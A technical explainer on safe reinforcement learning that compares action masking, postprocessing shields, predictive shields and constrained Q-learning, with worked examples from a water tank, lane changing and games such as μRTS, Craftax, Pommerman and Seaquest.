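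The mask also applies when the agent explores. A common exploration rule, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Krasowski and colleagues describe the masked version for DQN, which picks the random action uniformly from the safe action set. With ε = 0.1, the car above keeps its lane 95 per cent of the time and goes right 5 per cent of the time. The agent always executes the action it chose, so it can learn from the unmodified transition.

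A shield with memory, like the one for the water tank, also has to record which action the agent picked, because the next mask may depend on it.

### Learning in a smaller decision process

Masking changes the problem the agent learns, but the new problem is still an ordinary MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues build it by pairing each state of the environment with each state of the shield and deleting the unsafe actions from every pair. The remaining actions keep their transition probabilities and rewards. The theory of MDPs allows different states to have different actions, so an algorithm that converges on standard MDPs converges on this one too. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning with a table requires the agent to keep trying every available action in every state, which here means only the safe actions. According to *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026),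 learning with a known mask is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary reinforcement learning.

The agent converges to the best policy that uses only actions the test passes, which may earn less than the best safe policy if the test is overcautious. The convergence argument also requires the mask to be a fixed function of the state. A learned shield that changes as data come in, such as Waga and colleagues', keeps changing the decision process, so the argument applies only once the shield stops changing. The updates must stay within the reduced process, which for Q-learning means leaving unsafe actions out of the learning target. Masking does not give a deep network a convergence guarantee if it had none before.

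### What the learner has to see

For the convergence result to hold, Alshiekh and colleagues require the learner to observe the state of the shield as well as the state of the environment. The three-second valve rule illustrates why this condition is needed.

Suppose the agent observes the water level and the valve setting, but not how long the valve has been open. At level 60 with the valve open, the mask sometimes allows both actions and sometimes only "open". If the valve has just opened, choosing "open" is followed by another second in which the valve must stay open, and the average return is, say, 4. If the valve has been open for a while, the agent can close it at any time, and the average return after "open" is 8. Closing the valve, when allowed, returns 7.

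When the agent has a choice, it should leave the valve open, since 8 is more than 7. But the learner has one Q-value for "open" in both situations. If they come up equally often, that estimate settles near 6, which is less than 7, so the agent closes the valve. It then switches the valve more often, so more of its visits to level 60 come just after an opening, and the estimate falls further. The experience no longer comes from a fixed decision process, because the average effect of "open" depends on the agent's recent behaviour.

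The tank stays safe because the shield still uses the timer, but the agent earns less reward. Adding the timer to the learner's state fixes this. The timer needs three values (one second, two seconds, three or more), so a table of Q-values becomes three times as long.

Alshiekh and colleagues show that the learner can do without the extra information, observing only the environment, if every rule concerns only the present state and that state determines what the abstraction allows next. One example is a collision test that depends only on the cars' current positions and speeds.

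Another option is to show the learner the mask itself. *VAM* (2026), a method for training language models that uses chess as its test case, includes the mask in the state. A move outside the mask brings a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. As the penalty grows without limit, the probability that the optimal policy chooses such a move approaches zero. Showing the mask would help the tank controller only partly, because the mask is the same whether the valve will stay locked for one more second or two.

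### Masking a policy that outputs probabilities

Policy-gradient methods don't choose by Q-value. Their network outputs a score for each action, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z_a$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The agent samples an action from these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. To mask such a policy, the mechanism sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. With $m(s,a)$ equal to 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, the masked policy is

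$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

If the car's network gives "left" 0.5, "keep lane" 0.3 and "right" 0.2, and "left" is unsafe, the masked probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

Programmers usually replace the logit of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as $-10^8$, before the softmax. The exponential of that number rounds to zero, so the forbidden actions get zero probability. But in a dead end, where every action is unsafe, all the logits become $-10^8$. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives every unsafe action the same probability. The program therefore has to check for an empty safe action set before it samples.

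Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that policy gradient training still works when a mask outside the network changes its action probabilities. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies these methods, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable in the network's weights. In any given state, masking either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The gradient computed through the mask is therefore the true policy gradient of the masked policy, which is the policy the agent follows.

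Their example has four actions with equal logits and a return of 1 whatever the agent does. Each logit's gradient is the return multiplied by (1 − p) for the sampled action and by −p for any other, where p is that action's probability. If the agent samples the first action without a mask, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). With the third action masked, it is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the masked action's logit gets no update.

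It is a mistake to sample from the masked probabilities but compute the gradient from the unmasked ones. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. In the same example, all actions are equally good, so the average update should be zero, as it is with correct masking. With naive masking, the average update lowers the third logit by 0.25 and raises each of the others by about 0.08. Many algorithms first subtract an estimate of the average return, which reduces this error but removes it only if the estimate is exact.

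Naive masking did not always lower the score in their experiments, and it scored highest on the smallest map. But the policy changed far more from one update to the next than under any other strategy tested. On the largest map, agents with naive masking needed 49 per cent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 per cent with correct masking.

### Invalid moves in a strategy game

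Those experiments used μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point each time it harvested resources and 1 each time it delivered them to its base. An action has eight components, including which square's unit to command and what that unit should do. Usually only two squares hold a unit that the agent can command, so the chance of picking one of them at random is 1 in 8 on a 4×4 map and 1 in 288 on a 24×24 map. Huang and Ontañón could therefore increase the share of invalid actions by enlarging the map.

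They trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on maps of 4×4, 10×10, 16×16 and 24×24 squares. They ran each setting four times, for 500,000 steps per run. Some agents had a mask over the choice of which unit to command and which target to attack. Others had no mask but received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action.

| Map | Return with mask | Best return with any penalty | Return after removing the mask |
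|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The penalised agents mostly learned to avoid invalid actions on the larger maps but harvested almost nothing. The largest penalty was the worst choice overall, and Huang and Ontañón think it discouraged exploration. Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1 per cent of the training time on every map, while penalised agents on the 10×10 map needed between 1.6 and 3.4 per cent.

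The last column comes from agents that trained with the mask and then played without it. They still harvested, but on the two largest maps they tried to command an invalid unit 150 to 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps.

These actions were invalid in the game but not dangerous. An order to an empty square does nothing, so an agent without its mask can waste most of its moves and still score, whereas a car that made unsafe lane changes at that rate would crash. The study is good evidence that masking speeds up learning when most actions are useless, but it did not test safety.

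Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for the trouble without a mask. Take an exploration game in which "descend" works only on a staircase. Early in training the agent is nearly always somewhere else, where "descend" achieves nothing, so each update lowers its score. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so the score also falls on staircases that the agent has not reached yet. If there are $n$ actions, equally likely at the start, then after $T$ updates the probability of "descend" on an unvisited staircase is at most

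$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $K_T$ adds up the suppression from each update. It keeps growing as long as the action is worse than some valid alternative in the states visited and the network represents the staircase much as it represents those states. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the probability of "descend" on a staircase fell from 1/43 to below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1 in 100 for over 100 million.

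The unmasked agents eventually recovered. With the largest network, the final return in Craftax was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, and in a simpler version of the game the unmasked agent finished slightly ahead. The theory also applies only partly to safety, because it assumes that a forbidden action is always worse than an allowed one, while a risky lane change may well earn more reward until it causes a crash.

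Removing the mask after training did far more damage in Craftax than in μRTS, reducing the return from 45.6 to −0.9. Training with a mask does not teach the network where "descend" is valid, since the mask always supplies the answer. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict the mask, giving more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. Using these predictions instead of the true mask, the agent scored 43.2, about the same as the agent trained without any mask. The predictions were 99 per cent accurate. If that figure counts each action separately, a list of 43 actions still contains a wrong entry about every two or three steps, which is tolerable in a game but too often for a safety test.

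### Avoiding bombs in Pommerman

In Pommerman, a multiplayer game on an 11×11 board, the forbidden actions are lethal. Players move and place bombs to destroy walls and one another. A bomb explodes after ten steps and can kill the player who placed it. The game itself gives a reward only at the end.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how dangerous random exploration is in the game Pommerman. On a typical starting board, an agent that places a bomb and then acts at random has about a 40 per cent chance of killing itself. Even on an empty board, the chance is 16 per cent. In the worst case, a long corridor, only one of the $5^9$ (about two million) possible action sequences leads to safety. An agent may need eight bombs to clear a path to its opponents, and if each carries a 40 per cent risk, its chance of surviving all eight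 is less than 2 per cent.

The safety test checks whether the agent could still escape after an action. For each of the six actions (four moves, stopping and placing a bomb), a program works out where the agent would be. It then counts the fewest steps from there to a square that no bomb's flames can reach, and the steps until the first bomb that threatens the agent goes off. The action passes if the escape takes fewer steps than remain before the explosion. With four steps left, an action passes if shelter is three steps away but fails if it is four steps away.

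Gao and colleagues trained agents with PPO against opponents that never moved. Without pruning, the agents did not win once in five days and some 400,000 games, despite extra rewards for exploring, collecting items and destroying walls. With pruning, they learned the task. The researchers then tested the trained agents against SimpleAgent, the game's standard rule-based player. Playing alone against three copies of it, the agents won 40 to 43 per cent of games, compared with the roughly 25 per cent expected of an equally strong player. In two-against-two games they won 65 to 76 per cent. After further training, an agent that used an early version of the pruning program finished second among the learning agents in a 2018 competition.

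So a mask can determine whether an agent learns at all when exploration usually ends in death. But the test is exact only if the whole board is visible and the bombs and opponents don't move. In a real game, an opponent can step into the escape route and make an action that passed the test fatal. In the version with limited vision, the program treats unseen squares as walls, so it may also reject a move whose escape route is out of sight.

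### The cost of testing every action

Building a mask requires a safety test for every action at every step, regardless of which action the agent then chooses. Pommerman has only six actions to test, but Dota 2 has 1,837,080, according to a count cited by Huang and Ontañón. At a microsecond per test, a full mask for Dota 2 would take almost two seconds. Krasowski and colleagues therefore treat an efficient test as a practical requirement for masking. If the test can verify only one or a few actions in the time available, the agent has too few to choose from and cannot learn properly.

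A shield computed in advance, like the water tank's, avoids most of this work at run time because the program only has to look up each mask. For a robot in a 9×9 grid with bombs and walls, Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in two seconds. In Pommerman, the walls are in new places each game and the players keep changing the board, so the program has to compute the mask again at every step. The amount of computation grows at most with the square of the board's width, which is manageable at a width of 11.

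Some pruning doesn't depend on the state. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes static reduction, which shortens the list of actions once before training, from dynamic masking, which restores the flexibility that a fixed list gives up. It reviews an earlier program by Woo and Sung for a 5×5 version of noughts and crosses. The program gradually removed 99.67 per cent of all state-action pairs during learning and still played as well as ordinary Q-learning. The paper also describes encoding a long list of actions more compactly by splitting each action into a sequence of yes-or-no decisions; 21 would be enough for Dota 2.

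In μRTS, Huang and Ontañón handled a long list of actions by masking each component of an action separately. A 24×24 map has about three billion combinations, but the network outputs only 1,188 logits, one for each value of each component. This kind of mask takes little computation, but it cannot rule out a combination whose parts are each allowed. For example, a car might be able to speed up or change lanes safely, but not both at once. The μRTS agents could still issue invalid orders for the same reason, since the mask covered only two of the eight components.

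Reboul and colleagues study problems in which even a single test takes a lot of computation. In their example, each action refines the design of a building, and checking it against the project's constraints may take extensive simulation. Testing every refinement of every design in advance is infeasible, so the agent has to learn the mask as it goes.

If a linear score with $d$ unknown coefficients decides whether an action is valid, and each attempt reveals the exact score, then each attempt gives one linear equation in those coefficients. An agent that avoids every action it can already work out is invalid therefore makes at most $d$ invalid attempts before it knows the whole mask, however many states and actions there are.

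How much reward the agent risks depends on where it makes these attempts. Suppose an episode has 100 steps worth up to 1 point each, and an invalid action ends it. Testing a doubtful action on the first step risks about 100 points, while testing the same action at the end of a path the agent knows to be valid might risk only about 2. An algorithm that always assumes the most favourable mask consistent with its data keeps testing on the first step, because an untried action there might lead to the full 100 points. Reboul and colleagues prove that this algorithm is optimal in the worst case, but it loses a lot of reward on examples like this one. Their alternative plans a route to a point where the test risks little reward. In simulations on 1,000 small random problems, it lost less reward on average, and its advantage was largest when the agent started with a good approximation of the mask.

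Both algorithms learn where the safe action set ends by trying actions outside it. That is acceptable when an invalid action is a design that a simulator rejects, but not when it is a lane change on a real road.

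## Postprocessing: executing the highest-ranked safe action

In the simplest form of postprocessing, the agent proposes one action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues define the replacement as arbitrary but fixed, so the same unsafe proposal in the same situation always leads to the same replacement. This is enough for safety, but the replacement may be unrelated to what the agent was trying to achieve.

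To give the agent more influence, they let it submit a ranking instead. Each step then runs as follows.

1. The agent lists some or all of its actions in order of preference. An agent with Q-values sorts them from highest to lowest.
2. The shield applies the safety test to the top action, then to the next one down, and stops at the first that passes.
3. The shield executes that action and updates its own memory to match.
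4. If every action on the list fails, the shield executes a safe action from outside the list.

In the lane-changing example, the Q-values are 7 for "left", 5 for "keep lane" and 4 for "right", and another vehicle is alongside on the left. The shield rejects "left", then finds "keep lane" safe and executes it without testing "right". If the agent had listed only "left", the shield would have had to choose between the other two actions without the agent's ranking, and an arbitrary rule might have chosen "right".

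If the ranking contains every action, postprocessing can fail only in a dead end, a state where no action is safe. There, Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the least risky action available.

### Why fixed Q-values give the same action either way

The car in this example also keeps its lane under a mask, and the agreement is no coincidence. Suppose the shield works down a full ranking and executes $a^*$. Every action above $a^*$ has failed the test, so every other safe action is below it and has a Q-value no higher than its own. Therefore

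$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in S(s)} Q(s,a)$$

which is the action that preprocessing picks. (If two safe actions have equal Q-values, both arrangements need the same rule for breaking the tie.) The ranking doesn't even have to be complete. If at most $m$ actions are ever unsafe in the same state, a list of $m+1$ always contains a safe one.

So if a designer already has a trained Q-function and wants no further learning or exploration, pruning unsafe actions before the agent chooses leads to the same behaviour as pruning them afterwards. Any difference in results must come from the training that produced the Q-values, from exploration, or from the amount of computation required.

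Postprocessing changes how often the agent explores each safe action. With ε = 0.1, the masked car kept its lane 95 per cent of the time and went right 5 per cent of the time. Without a mask, the agent draws its exploratory action from all three. When it draws "left", the shield moves on to the best remaining action, which is "keep lane", so the car goes right only 3.3 per cent of the time. The difference disappears if the exploring agent submits a randomly shuffled ranking, because each safe action is then equally likely to rank highest among the safe ones.

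### Choosing the substitute

The choice of substitute matters more when the policy outputs probabilities. Suppose the policy gives "left" 0.5, "keep lane" 0.3 and "right" 0.2, and "left" is unsafe. Half the time the agent samples "left" and the shield must replace it, so the substitution rule determines how that 0.5 is divided between "keep lane" and "right".

| Rule | Keep lane | Right |
|---|---|---|
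| Masking before the choice | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Random safe action | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Next in rank | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fixed fallback to "right" | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Masking divides the 0.5 in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Random substitution adds 0.25 to the probability of each safe action. The next-in-rank rule adds all of the 0.5 to "keep lane", and the fixed fallback adds all of it to "right", so the agent's least preferred action becomes its most frequent one. In general, if the unsafe actions have total probability $U$, random substitution executes a safe action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s) + U/|S(s)|$.

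A shield can also reproduce the masked probabilities exactly by resampling from the policy until a safe action is drawn, instead of choosing a substitute. In this example, that takes two samples on average and gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Resampling becomes slow when the policy puts nearly all its probability on unsafe actions.

Krasowski and colleagues observe that random substitution encourages exploration and discourages exploitation. The effect is strong when the agent already has clear preferences. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 to the unsafe action, 0.49 to one safe action and 0.01 to the other, "right". Masking would raise the probability of "right" to 0.02, but random substitution would raise it to 0.26. Early in training, when the agent's preferences are mostly noise, the extra exploration may help. The next-in-rank rule instead relies on those preferences from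 the start.

Engineers can verify a fixed fallback action in advance, but using it gives the agent a disproportionate amount of experience with that action. Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when a situation is too complex to work out the safe action set in time. Koenighofer and colleagues also mention choosing a safe action similar to the one the agent chose. This makes sense for compass headings, which have neighbours, but less sense for actions like "keep lane" and "right".

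The choice of substitute can matter only when more than one safe action is left, and there is little evidence on which substitute is best. Krasowski and colleagues cite an energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues (2023) in which a fail-safe substitute performed better than random sampling. But they consider it an open question how much the choice matters, especially for complex tasks.

The convergence argument for masking also applies to postprocessing, provided that whenever a ranking contains no safe action, the shield draws the substitute from a probability distribution that does not change over time. The distribution may depend on the state and the ranking, but a shield that refined its substitutes during training would lose the convergence guarantee.

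### Shielding a finished policy

Koenighofer and colleagues note that PPO and deep Q-learning have masked versions, but that preprocessing can be hard to integrate with an algorithm that has none. A postprocessing shield needs only the agent's output, so it can be added to a policy that has finished learning, even one trained by someone else, and the agent needs no information about the shield. A DQN is especially convenient because it already computes a Q-value for every action, which gives the shield a full ranking without extra computation. If a policy outputs only a single action, the shield has no ranking to use, and the result of replacing an unsafe action depends on how the substitute is chosen.

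The agent doesn't need to know about the shield once learning is over, but during learning, not knowing can cause the same problem as a hidden mask. For example, if a water-tank agent cannot see the valve's timer, choosing "close" would sometimes close the valve and sometimes leave it open, and the agent could not tell why. As with masking, the solution is to include the shield's state in the agent's observations.

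Postprocessing can also save a lot of testing. A full mask takes $n$ tests for $n$ actions, whereas a shield working down a ranking stops at the first safe action. If $s$ actions are safe and the ranking is unrelated to safety, the average number of tests is

$$\frac{n+1}{s+1}$$

For the car with two safe actions out of three, this takes 1.33 tests on average instead of 3. For Dota 2, if half the actions were safe, it would take about two tests on average instead of 1.8 million.

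The shield has to run more tests when safe actions are rare. If only one action is safe, it tests half the list on average and the whole list at worst. The agent's ranking may also require more tests than a random order, since an agent that was never penalized for unsafe choices can easily rank several of them at the top. A system with a strict deadline can limit the number of tests and then use an already verified fallback. With a limit of one test, the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of actions, which Krasowski and colleagues describe as the ideal case for replacement.

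### Grid worlds, a car and two games

Alshiekh and colleagues tried the method on several simulated tasks. In the simplest, a robot using tabular Q-learning had to visit coloured regions on a 9×9 grid in a set order, without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. When it ranked three actions and was penalized for each corrected choice, the robot never broke a rule and learned faster than without a shield. An unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions did not reach the same maximum reward.

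The more informative test used a 15×9 grid in which another robot circled the centre. Alshiekh and colleagues compared an unshielded learner with shielded learners that ranked either one or three actions, each with and without penalties for corrected choices. Only the learner that ranked three actions without penalties found the optimal path. The other shielded learners stayed safe but settled on worse routes.

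The robot has only four moves, so a ranking of three is effectively complete. If all three are unsafe, the shield can only pick the fourth. With a ranking of one, the shield chooses the substitute whenever the robot proposes an unsafe action. The result fits the view that arbitrary substitutes hurt learning, but ranking length cannot fully explain it, because the ranking of three with penalties also failed to find the best path. Penalties change the Q-values and therefore the order of later rankings. Alshiekh and colleagues also do not report how many times they repeated the runs, so chance may have contributed.

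In the driving task, a car had to circle a block clockwise in a 480×480-pixel world. It moved 3 pixels per step, could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step, and chose among eight headings with a DQN. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. That distance leaves enough room to react, since a 90-degree turn takes 12 steps and carries the car about 23 pixels towards the wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The agent submitted only one action per step and received no penalty for unsafe choices, so even an arbitrary substitute from the shield can be good enough.

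The best example of a shield around an unmodified agent is Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. The agent was a standard DQN whose only input was the screen. The shield read the oxygen level, the depth and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. It forced the submarine to surface before the oxygen ran out, and kept it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers. The agent's score was about the same with and without the shield, but only the shielded agent always obeyed both rules. A shield can use information that the agent doesn't have, if someone can supply it.

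The conference version of the paper has a maze game like Pac-Man instead of Seaquest, and the shielded player cleared the maze from the first episode onwards. The shield also sped up learning in the water tank, where Alshiekh and colleagues used a ranking of one with both Q-learning and SARSA, a related on-policy algorithm whose learning target uses the next action the agent takes. The tank has only two actions, so if one is unsafe the shield can only substitute the other, and a longer ranking would make no difference.

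All these experiments compare learning with a shield to learning without one. Since none of them tests postprocessing against preprocessing, the faster learning is not evidence for putting the shield after the agent rather than before it.

### Choosing a safe action by predicted performance

Even with a full ranking, the agent can choose poorly if it learned its Q-values without the shield. Those values estimate the return when no later action is blocked. Suppose a robot has learned a straight route to its goal, and someone then builds a wall across it. The shield rejects "forward", so the robot takes its next choice and steps aside. In the new cell, the old Q-values rank the move back to the original route highest. The robot returns to the wall, steps aside again and can repeat these safe steps forever without reaching its goal.

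*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this problem by revising the Q-values on the spot. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also builds a model of the environment and trains on simulated transitions. Jin and colleagues criticise random and fixed substitutes for ignoring how the choice affects later performance. They also point out that ranking requires the designer to choose in advance how many actions the agent proposes.

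Their shield works on a trained agent. At each step, it checks whether the agent's preferred course stays safe over a prediction horizon of $N$ steps. If it does, the shield doesn't intervene. Otherwise, the shield makes a temporary copy of the Q-values for the states within reach. It then simulates moves among these states, replaces each unsafe move with a safe one, and updates the copy with the predicted rewards. The copy then reflects what the agent can achieve with the shield in place. The agent uses the copy to pick its action, with a small chance of picking at random instead, and the shield tests that action again before executing it.

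The safety proof is short because the last test allows only verified actions. Proving optimality requires many more assumptions: the model is complete, the horizon covers every state the agent can reach, the environment does not change, and the learning parameters are suitable. In practice, a short horizon saves computation but risks short-sighted choices. The shield does not change the original Q-values, because an obstacle that blocks the way now may be gone a few steps later.

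Jin and colleagues tested the shield on two grids of at most 7×7 cells. The robot could move in four directions or stop. It gained 50 for reaching the goal and lost 50 for a collision and 1 per step. After training, they added a wall across the best route in one grid. In the other, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third step. The figures below are averages over six starting cells per grid.

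| Method | Path length ÷ optimum, new wall | Path length ÷ optimum, delayed gate | Seconds per step, new wall | Seconds per step, delayed gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q retrained on the new grid | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.718 | 0.729 |
| Shield that always substitutes "stop" | never arrives | 1.000 | – | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | never arrives | 1.073 | – | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.150 | 0.936 |
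| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.764 | 0.965 |

The unshielded agent collided with the new obstacle in both grids. The shield that substitutes "stop" left the robot permanently stuck at the wall. With a horizon of zero, the robot was still going round in a loop after 30 steps. Increasing the horizon by one let it find a way round without retraining. The paths remain slightly longer than the optimum because Jin and colleagues keep occasional random moves to get the robot out of loops.

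Stopping was the best substitute at the gate only because the gate opened soon after the robot arrived. If it had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, a detour would have been better, but the robot with the "stop" shield would still have waited. A fixed fallback can therefore look excellent or useless depending on a task detail such as when a gate opens.

These tests compared prediction only with the shield that stops the agent, so they don't show whether prediction works better than taking the next action in the ranking. Prediction also takes time. At the wall, a step with $N=2$ took about 50 per cent longer than one with $N=1$, and the path was less than 2 per cent shorter. Moving obstacles are harder to handle, because a hard guarantee has to cover every place they might go. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle able to move one cell per step could be in any of up to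 25 cells by the third predicted step, which is more than half of either grid.

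## Building the pruning into the Q-learning update

The robot went round in circles at the new wall because it had learned its Q-values before anything blocked the route. Jin and colleagues correct such values while the robot acts. If the designer has the safety test before training starts, the agent can instead learn values that take the test into account. Constrained Q-learning does this with one change to the learning target.

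### What a filter on finished Q-values can lose

Safe policy extraction is the simplest way to add constraints to Q-learning. The agent learns as if it could take any action, and a filter removes the unsafe ones only when the agent acts.

Every executed action passes the test, but the agent may rank the passing actions wrongly, because the Q-values are computed as if no filter will apply later. Kalweit and colleagues use a small counterexample to prove that the resulting policy may not be the best safe one.

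In the example, the agent first chooses between an upper and a lower path. The lower path ends with a reward of 2. The upper path forks further on, and one branch leads through an unsafe state to a reward of 3, while the other avoids that state and ends with a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0. Without discounting, ordinary Q-learning gives the first decision these values:

$$Q(\text{up}) = \max(3, 1) = 3, \qquad Q(\text{down}) = 2$$

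Both first moves pass the safety test because a safe route continues from each, so the filter removes neither and the agent goes up. At the fork, the filter removes the branch worth 3, which leaves only the one worth 1. Constrained Q-learning excludes the unsafe branch from the maximum while it learns, so its value for "up" is 1 and the agent goes down.

| Method | Q-value of "up" | Q-value of "down" | First move | Return |
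|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, no filter | 3 | 2 | up | 3, through the unsafe state |
| Safe policy extraction | 3 | 2 | up | 1 |
| Constrained Q-learning | 1 | 2 | down | 2 |

The upper path is safe but worth less than its Q-value, so a better safety test would not help here. The loss also has no upper limit. If the safe branch ended with −100 instead of 1, ordinary Q-learning would still give "up" a value of 3, and the filtered agent would still go up.

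The ordinary maximum includes every action the constrained one does, so exact ordinary Q-values are never lower than exact constrained ones. The best safe return therefore lies between what the filtered agent earns and what its Q-values predict (between 1 and 3 in the example). If the filter never intervenes, the two are equal and the filtered policy is optimal, so filtering loses nothing. A trained agent that earns far less than its Q-values predict may have this problem, although errors in the Q-values can produce the same gap.

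Another counterexample comes from problems where actions are unavailable for reasons unrelated to safety. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) studies systems such as online advertising, where an advert drops out when its campaign ends or its budget runs low. In the paper's example, the agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 0.5 or move to a second state, also for 0.5. In the second state, one action earns a reward of 1 but is available only with probability $p$, and the other earns 0 and is always available. Both actions lead back to the first state.

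An agent that learns as if every action were always available moves to the second state whenever it can. It alternately earns 0.5 and $p$, averaging $(0.5+p)/2$ per step. With $p = 0.2$, that is 0.35, 30 per cent less than it would earn by staying put. The filtered policy is worse than staying whenever $p$ is below 0.5.

### The constrained update

Constrained Q-learning keeps the ordinary update but takes the maximum over the safe action set of the next state:

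$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a' \in S(s')} Q(s',a')\right)$$

In the earlier example of the car behind a lorry, the estimate for "left" rose from 5 to 5.12 with $\alpha = 0.1$, because the best Q-value in the new state was 6. If that 6 belongs to a second move to the left, which another vehicle makes unsafe, and the best safe action has a Q-value of 4, then the constrained target is $0.8 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.4$. The same experience now lowers the estimate for overtaking slightly, from 5 to 4.94.

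Once the estimate for "left" falls, it lowers the targets of actions that lead to this state, and later updates carry the effect back to earlier states. This is how losing the branch worth 3 affects the first decision in the counterexample.

Restricting the maximum to safe actions does not prevent a table of Q-values from converging. If the entries of two tables differ by at most $D$, their maxima over the same safe action set also differ by at most $D$, so after one full sweep of exact updates the tables differ by at most $\gamma D$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 sweeps reduce the largest error to less than a tenth of its original size.

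In practice, the updates use samples instead of exact averages, and Boutilier and colleagues prove that these sampled updates also converge. Their theorem requires bounded rewards and, for each state-action pair, learning rates that add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of $1/n$ at the pair's $n$th update satisfies both learning-rate conditions, provided the agent keeps updating every pair. A safe action set that depends only on the state is the special case in which each action's availability in a given state is either 0 or 1.

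In the general case, the set of available actions varies at random but depends only on the current state. The value of an available action then does not depend on which other actions are available. The best policy is therefore a fixed ranking of the actions in each state, from which the agent takes the highest-ranked available one. A postprocessing shield with a full ranking does this, so it can be optimal if the ranking comes from constrained Q-values. The result does not cover the water tank with a hidden timer, because the set there depends on how long ago the valve moved.

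### Constrained DQN, line by line

Constrained DQN (CDQN) applies the update to a neural network. The basic version has a training loop and a separate execution loop. Before training, the program creates a Q-network $Q$ and a target network $Q'$ and puts the recorded transitions in the replay buffer. It then repeats five steps.

1. Draw a random batch of $n$ transitions $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s_{i+1})$ from the buffer.
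2. Apply every constraint to every action in each next state, which gives the safe action sets $S(s_{i+1})$.
3. Compute the learning target for each transition, with the maximum over that set only:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a \in S(s_{i+1})} Q'(s_{i+1}, a)$$

4. Adjust the weights of $Q$ to reduce the mean squared error $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(y_i - Q(s_i,a_i)\right)^2$.
5. Move the weights of the target network a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards those of $Q$.

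The fraction in the last step can be tiny. *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2019), an earlier lane-changing study with the ordinary target, used $\tau = 0.0001$. At that value, the target network would need about 6,900 updates to close half the gap to a fixed $Q$.

The execution loop has three steps.

1. Observe the current state $s_t$.
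2. Compute its safe action set $S(s_t)$.
3. Take the action in that set with the highest Q-value.

This is the same execution rule as in safe policy extraction. The two methods differ only in the third training step, so any difference in behaviour comes from the Q-values. Masked DQN, as Krasowski and colleagues define it, also computes its target from the maximum Q-value over the safe actions in the next state. It is therefore the same as constrained Q-learning, except that the agent also explores within the safe action set.

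Taking the maximum over only the safe actions also reduces overestimation, because a maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. If three actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. The average overestimate falls to 0.56 with two actions and zero with one. Huegle and colleagues reduced the same bias by training two pairs of networks and using the lower prediction. A programmer can combine that method with the constrained target.

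### Two masks, for two different states

The program needs the safe action set of the next state when it computes a target, and that of the current state when the agent acts. A common mistake is to mask unsafe actions only when the agent acts. The agent then behaves safely, so the error does not show up in its safety record, but its Q-values are still computed as if it could take unsafe actions.

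The mistake takes a different form if the agent learns while it acts under a mask. The agent never takes the unsafe actions, so it never corrects their Q-values, yet the unmasked target can still use them. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, and all Q-values start at 0. If each state has at least one unsafe action, that action keeps its value of 0, which is higher than any accurate estimate. The target for an ordinary step is then $-1 + 0.9 \times 0 = -1$, and the target for the final step to the goal is also −1. Every safe action therefore ends up with a Q-value of −1, and the robot learns nothing about where the goal is.

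With positive rewards, the same starting values would do no harm in a table, because the untried actions would rarely have the highest value. With a neural network, however, the estimated value of an untried action depends on what the network learned about other actions and states, and may be far too high.

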